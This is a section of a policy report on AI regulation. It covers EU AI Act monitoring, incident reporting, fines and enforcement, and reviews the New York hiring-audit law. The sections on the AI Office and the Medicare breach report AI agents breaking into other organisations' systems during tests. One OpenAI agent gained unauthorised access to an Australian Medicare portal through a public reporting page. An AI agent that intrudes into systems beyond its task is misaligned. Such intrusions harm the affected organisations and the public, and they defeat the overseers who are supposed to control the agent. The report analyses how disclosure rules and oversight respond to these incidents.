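| What went wrong | Where the fault lies | What another law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them | Design | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses it |
| Reports are scattered over company websites, and new ones overwrite old ones | Design | Keep a public register that includes past versions |
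| Ratios ignore the employer's real cut-off and applicants of unknown sex or race | Design | Require results at the real cut-off, with bounds for missing data |
| Publishing a bad result is riskier than publishing none | Design | Make an audit on the register a condition of using the tool |
| Complaints went astray | Enforcement | Test the complaints line, as the Comptroller did |
| The department found one problem where the Comptroller found 17 | Enforcement | Have technical staff recheck a sample of audits |

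Sources disagree about whether the law lets the department investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues say it does not, which would make the department's passivity a flaw in the law's design. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The second account seems more likely, since the department defended itself by citing a lack of resources rather than a lack of power.

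The lesson about scope applies most directly to other laws. Colorado's law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, which is a lower bar than New York's but also depends on how the deployer uses the tool internally. The EU's AI Act handles scope better because it classifies systems by their intended purpose and requires providers to register any exemption they claim. Inspectors in Europe can therefore start from a list of companies that say they are exempt, which inspectors in New York don't have.

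It is harder to say whether other legislatures should follow New York in setting no pass mark. Without one, an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum ratio but admit that it would be arbitrary and blunt. A minimum would also give employers more reason to pick a favourable period, pool their data with a company that has better ratios, or leave applicants who would lower their ratio in the "unknown" category. A legislature that wants a threshold should settle the rules on data first.

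Other lessons apply less widely. A city has little power over software vendors based elsewhere, so New York put the duty on local employers, which often can't see how their tools work. A state or the EU can require the developer to supply the data. The impact ratio suits decisions in which every group should have a similar chance of success. It would be a poor measure for the triage system in Lyon, because patients over 80 should be rated most urgent more often than patients of 20.

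## Monitoring, reporting and enforcement after release

The New York audits examine a hiring tool once a year, using past data. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as people use it, report serious harm within days and give authorities the records they need to investigate. These duties can reveal failures that no test before release could have found, but only if somebody learns whether the system's answers were right.

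Most of these duties have no practical effect yet. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the articles on monitoring and incident reports have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Logs and monitoring plans

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people notice when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The Act lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification. These include the times of each use, the database searched and the people who verified a match. Other providers decide which events are relevant. For the triage system in Lyon, a useful log would contain the software version,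 the intake note, the suggested urgency level and the nurse's final decision.

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for loan scoring, because a borrower may default after two years, when the bank would no longer have a record of the score. The supervisor could argue that a suitable period for loans is much longer.

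Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan in the technical file. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026, but under the amended Act it only has to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers will therefore have wide freedom to decide what to measure and how often, although an authority can check whether they followed their plans.

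The provider must monitor the system after release, but the deployer usually has the data. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform providers "where relevant". A provider that needs to know which borrowers defaulted should require that data in its contract with the bank.

### Checking declared accuracy every month

Suppose the hospital in Lyon declares that its triage system assigns the right urgency level to 92 per cent of patients, and has set a minimum of 90 per cent. Each month, a computer picks 200 patients at random. Three senior doctors agree on an urgency level for each patient without seeing the system's suggestion, and the hospital compares the two.

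| Month | Suggestions right, out of 200 | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 185 | 92.5% | 88.8% to 96.2% |
| November | 183 | 91.5% | 87.6% to 95.4% |
| December | 178 | 89% | 84.7% to 93.3% |
| January | 168 | 84% | 78.9% to 89.1% |

The first two months fit the declared figure, and December is ambiguous. In January the whole interval lies below 90 per cent, so bad luck probably isn't the explanation. If a new strain of flu is causing the errors, no test run the previous spring could have revealed the problem. The logs help the hospital find the cause. If the software version hasn't changed and 20 of January's 32 errors concern patients with flu, nurses can ignore the suggestions for those patients while the contractor works on a fix.

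The sample has to be random because counting only the errors that nurses report would miss the ones nobody noticed. If the hospital records how it drew the sample, an inspector can repeat the draw and check whether anyone left out difficult patients.

Smaller declines take longer to detect. If accuracy fell to 88 per cent and stayed there, a typical month's interval would run from 83.5 to 92.5 per cent. The hospital would need about six months of samples before the interval was entirely below 90 per cent. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. Cutting the monthly chance to 0.5 per cent reduces the yearly figure to about 6 per cent, but the hospital will then take longer to notice real declines. At five minutes per case, the three doctors would spend a total of 50 hours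 a month on the work.

### When nobody knows the right answer

This method needs a right answer for every case in the sample, and many deployers can't get one.

Sometimes a system's decision prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 800 of 1,000 applicants and the employer hires 100 of the other 200. A year later, 80 of them are doing well. The employer can report an 80 per cent success rate, but that figure would be the same whether 50 or 400 of the rejected applicants would also have done well. To find out, the employer would have to hire some rejected applicants at random. A bank can run this kind of test more cheaply by making small loans to a random sample of people its system would refuse and accepting the losses as the cost of the information.

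In other cases, evidence of whether a system works comes too late. A bank can judge a credit-scoring system only after enough borrowers have defaulted, and by then the supplier may have replaced it. Missed payments in the first three months are an earlier signal, but the bank first has to show that they predict defaults.

The evidence of whether a system was right may also be in another organization's records. A patient whom the triage system rates as low urgency may go home, collapse a week later and be taken to a different hospital. The first hospital may never hear about it, and the developer of the underlying language model knows even less.

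Deployers in these situations can still count complaints and overruled decisions, and track changes in the kinds of cases they receive. A sudden rise in either count, or a sudden shift in the cases, is a good reason to investigate, but a system can get worse without affecting any of these.

### Reporting serious incidents

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which a system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

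- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It also sets final deadlines, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. American state laws set their own deadlines.

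| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Most serious incidents | 15 days | National authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | National authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | National authority |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
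| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |

The first three rows have exceptions. If the same company built both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it, the company generally reports to the AI Office under the 2026 amendments. If the triage system is also a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law covers the rest.

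A provider can send an incomplete first report and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A contractor that fixed the triage system before telling them might destroy the only evidence of why it failed.

The hospital would not have to report its January results on their own, because a fall in accuracy is not on the list of harms. The reporting deadline would start if the hospital learned that a patient had died after the system underestimated how ill she was. An organisation that doesn't look for such cases has less to report, so a low number of reported incidents can result from either a safe system or poor monitoring.

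SB 53 covers much less. Its critical safety incidents include tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model, if the result is death or injury. They also include harm from the catastrophic risks the law defines, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases those risks.

### Powers and fines

Authorities in the EU have stronger rights than any of the assessors whom AI companies have invited in.

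| Power | National authorities, over high-risk systems | AI Office, over general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | All documentation and the data used for training, validation and testing (Article 74) | Documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance (Article 91) |
| Test | Evaluate a system that may present a risk (Article 79) | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92) |
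| Inspect source code | Only if it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient (Article 74) | As part of an evaluation (Article 92) |
| Intervene | Order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system (Article 79) | Require the provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) |

The amended Act still lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model if it can't finish its investigation without it. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. In Lyon, the authority might then learn whether the model or the hospital's old notes caused the system to underrate heart attacks in women.

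Article 99 sets three maximum fines: €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities false or incomplete information. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. For most other breaches, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

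Article 99 does not list late incident reporting as a breach, so each member state sets its own penalty for it. But a provider with no procedure for reporting incidents would breach Article 17 and could face the middle tier of fines. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request for information or answering it falsely.

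### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The Spanish technology blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

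The Commission then became more outspoken. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a spokesman who said on 11 September that it was high time for developers to "get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the AI Office sent these requests because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Such requests have an advantage over voluntary disclosure because the AI Office can choose the questions and fine a company for a false answer.

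The Commission's legal position is less certain. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) report that lawyers question how far the Act reaches. Article 2 excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these break-ins happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's "development" as well as its use. The Commission's case therefore seems stronger for models already on sale in the EU than for unreleased ones.

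The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, or about one for each provider it questioned. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks to examine one question at Anthropic. The unit can probably investigate a few companies thoroughly, but not all of them at once.

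National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, are further behind. Article 70 requires them to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but only 8 of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the others time to catch up, though naming a contact point is little evidence of how many qualified inspectors a country has.

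### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems, including a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run its own instructions on the server through a public reporting page, without a password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files.

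OpenAI discovered the breach itself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the following timeline:

- **Mid-August:** OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face break-in.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **11 September:** Someone at the agency reads the email.
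- **15 September:** The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity.
- **22 September:** The agency first asks OpenAI for details.

The government therefore found out after 84 days. OpenAI itself didn't know for roughly the first 58 days, and it took about 26 more to tell the agency. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have shortened the delay by about 11 days. Discovering what happened sooner would have required better monitoring of agents during training and tests. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Article 73 addresses this by allowing an incomplete first report.

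None of the AI laws described here clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the intrusion. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market and incidents in EU countries. Article 55 might have required a report, but to the AI Office in Brussels. SB 53 would probably not apply, because nobody appears to have died or been injured, and any report under it would go to California. Australia said it would investigate whether the intrusion broke the law, but a ban on hacking does not by itself create a duty to report it.

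The Australian side was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays in Canberra documented in emails and texts, and the agency took 12 days to contact OpenAI. A reporting duty therefore needs both a deadline and a named recipient who can act on the report.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a law much older than modern AI to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation that began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*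 (October 2026).

The companies knew about the incidents before the regulators did, and much of what became public came from their own announcements. In Europe, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Neither company had a general duty under consumer law to report incidents to the FTC. That law bans unfair and deceptive practices, and the FTC can use a subpoena to make a company answer questions, but the agency must first decide to ask.

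The FTC can still use the ban on deception to check what a company told customers about its safeguards against its internal records. A company that promised nothing would be harder to catch this way. To prove a practice unfair, the agency must generally show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. That test is poorly suited to cases where the victim is another company or a foreign government. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this law, though it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

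### Liability or checks before release

After something has gone wrong, the FTC examines what the company did. Liability also applies after the fact, by making whoever caused harm pay for it. The best argument for liability is that nobody has to predict every failure or set a pass mark in advance. A court only has to decide whether the triage system should have recognised one woman's heart attack, which is much easier than defining "appropriate" accuracy for every hospital. Liability also gives the developer, who knows the system best, a financial reason to look for dangers that no inspector would think of.

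The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when this incentive fails. For example, the injured people may never sue, or the company may be unable to pay. Suppose the housing benefit agency wrongly refuses 400 people a year, who lose €2,000 each. A better review would cost €300,000 and prevent half of these errors, saving claimants €400,000. If everyone claimed compensation, the agency would save money by improving the review. If only one in five did, the agency would save only €80,000 in compensation and have no financial reason to improve the review.

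Many people harmed by AI don't know that a system made a mistake, or can't prove it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, helps with proof. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if a company withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose. But it covers only injury, property damage and lost data, so it won't compensate someone for a wrongly refused loan or job.

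The best argument for checks before release is that some harm is irreversible or too large for anyone to pay for. Compensation can't bring back a patient who has died, and a developer with $500 million in revenue could not cover a disaster that cost many billions. Prior checks also protect people who would never learn they had a claim. But these checks find only what a test can reveal, so they miss very rare failures and failures caused by conditions that arise after release, such as next winter's flu.

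It therefore seems sensible to rely mainly on checks before release where a single failure could be catastrophic, and to combine a modest check before release with compulsory sampling and liability where errors are common and reversible. For loans and benefits, sampling is the most important of these three measures because it can reveal errors that the people affected never noticed.

Neither a check at release nor liability suits the Medicare breach well. The breach was found in a review of training and evaluation activity, so a check at release could have come too late. Liability would also provide only a weak incentive, because courts normally award damages for the harm that happened, not the harm that could have happened, and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor. Aviation regulators learn from near misses by requiring pilots and airlines to report them. Neither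 Article 73 nor SB 53 contains a general duty to report near misses.
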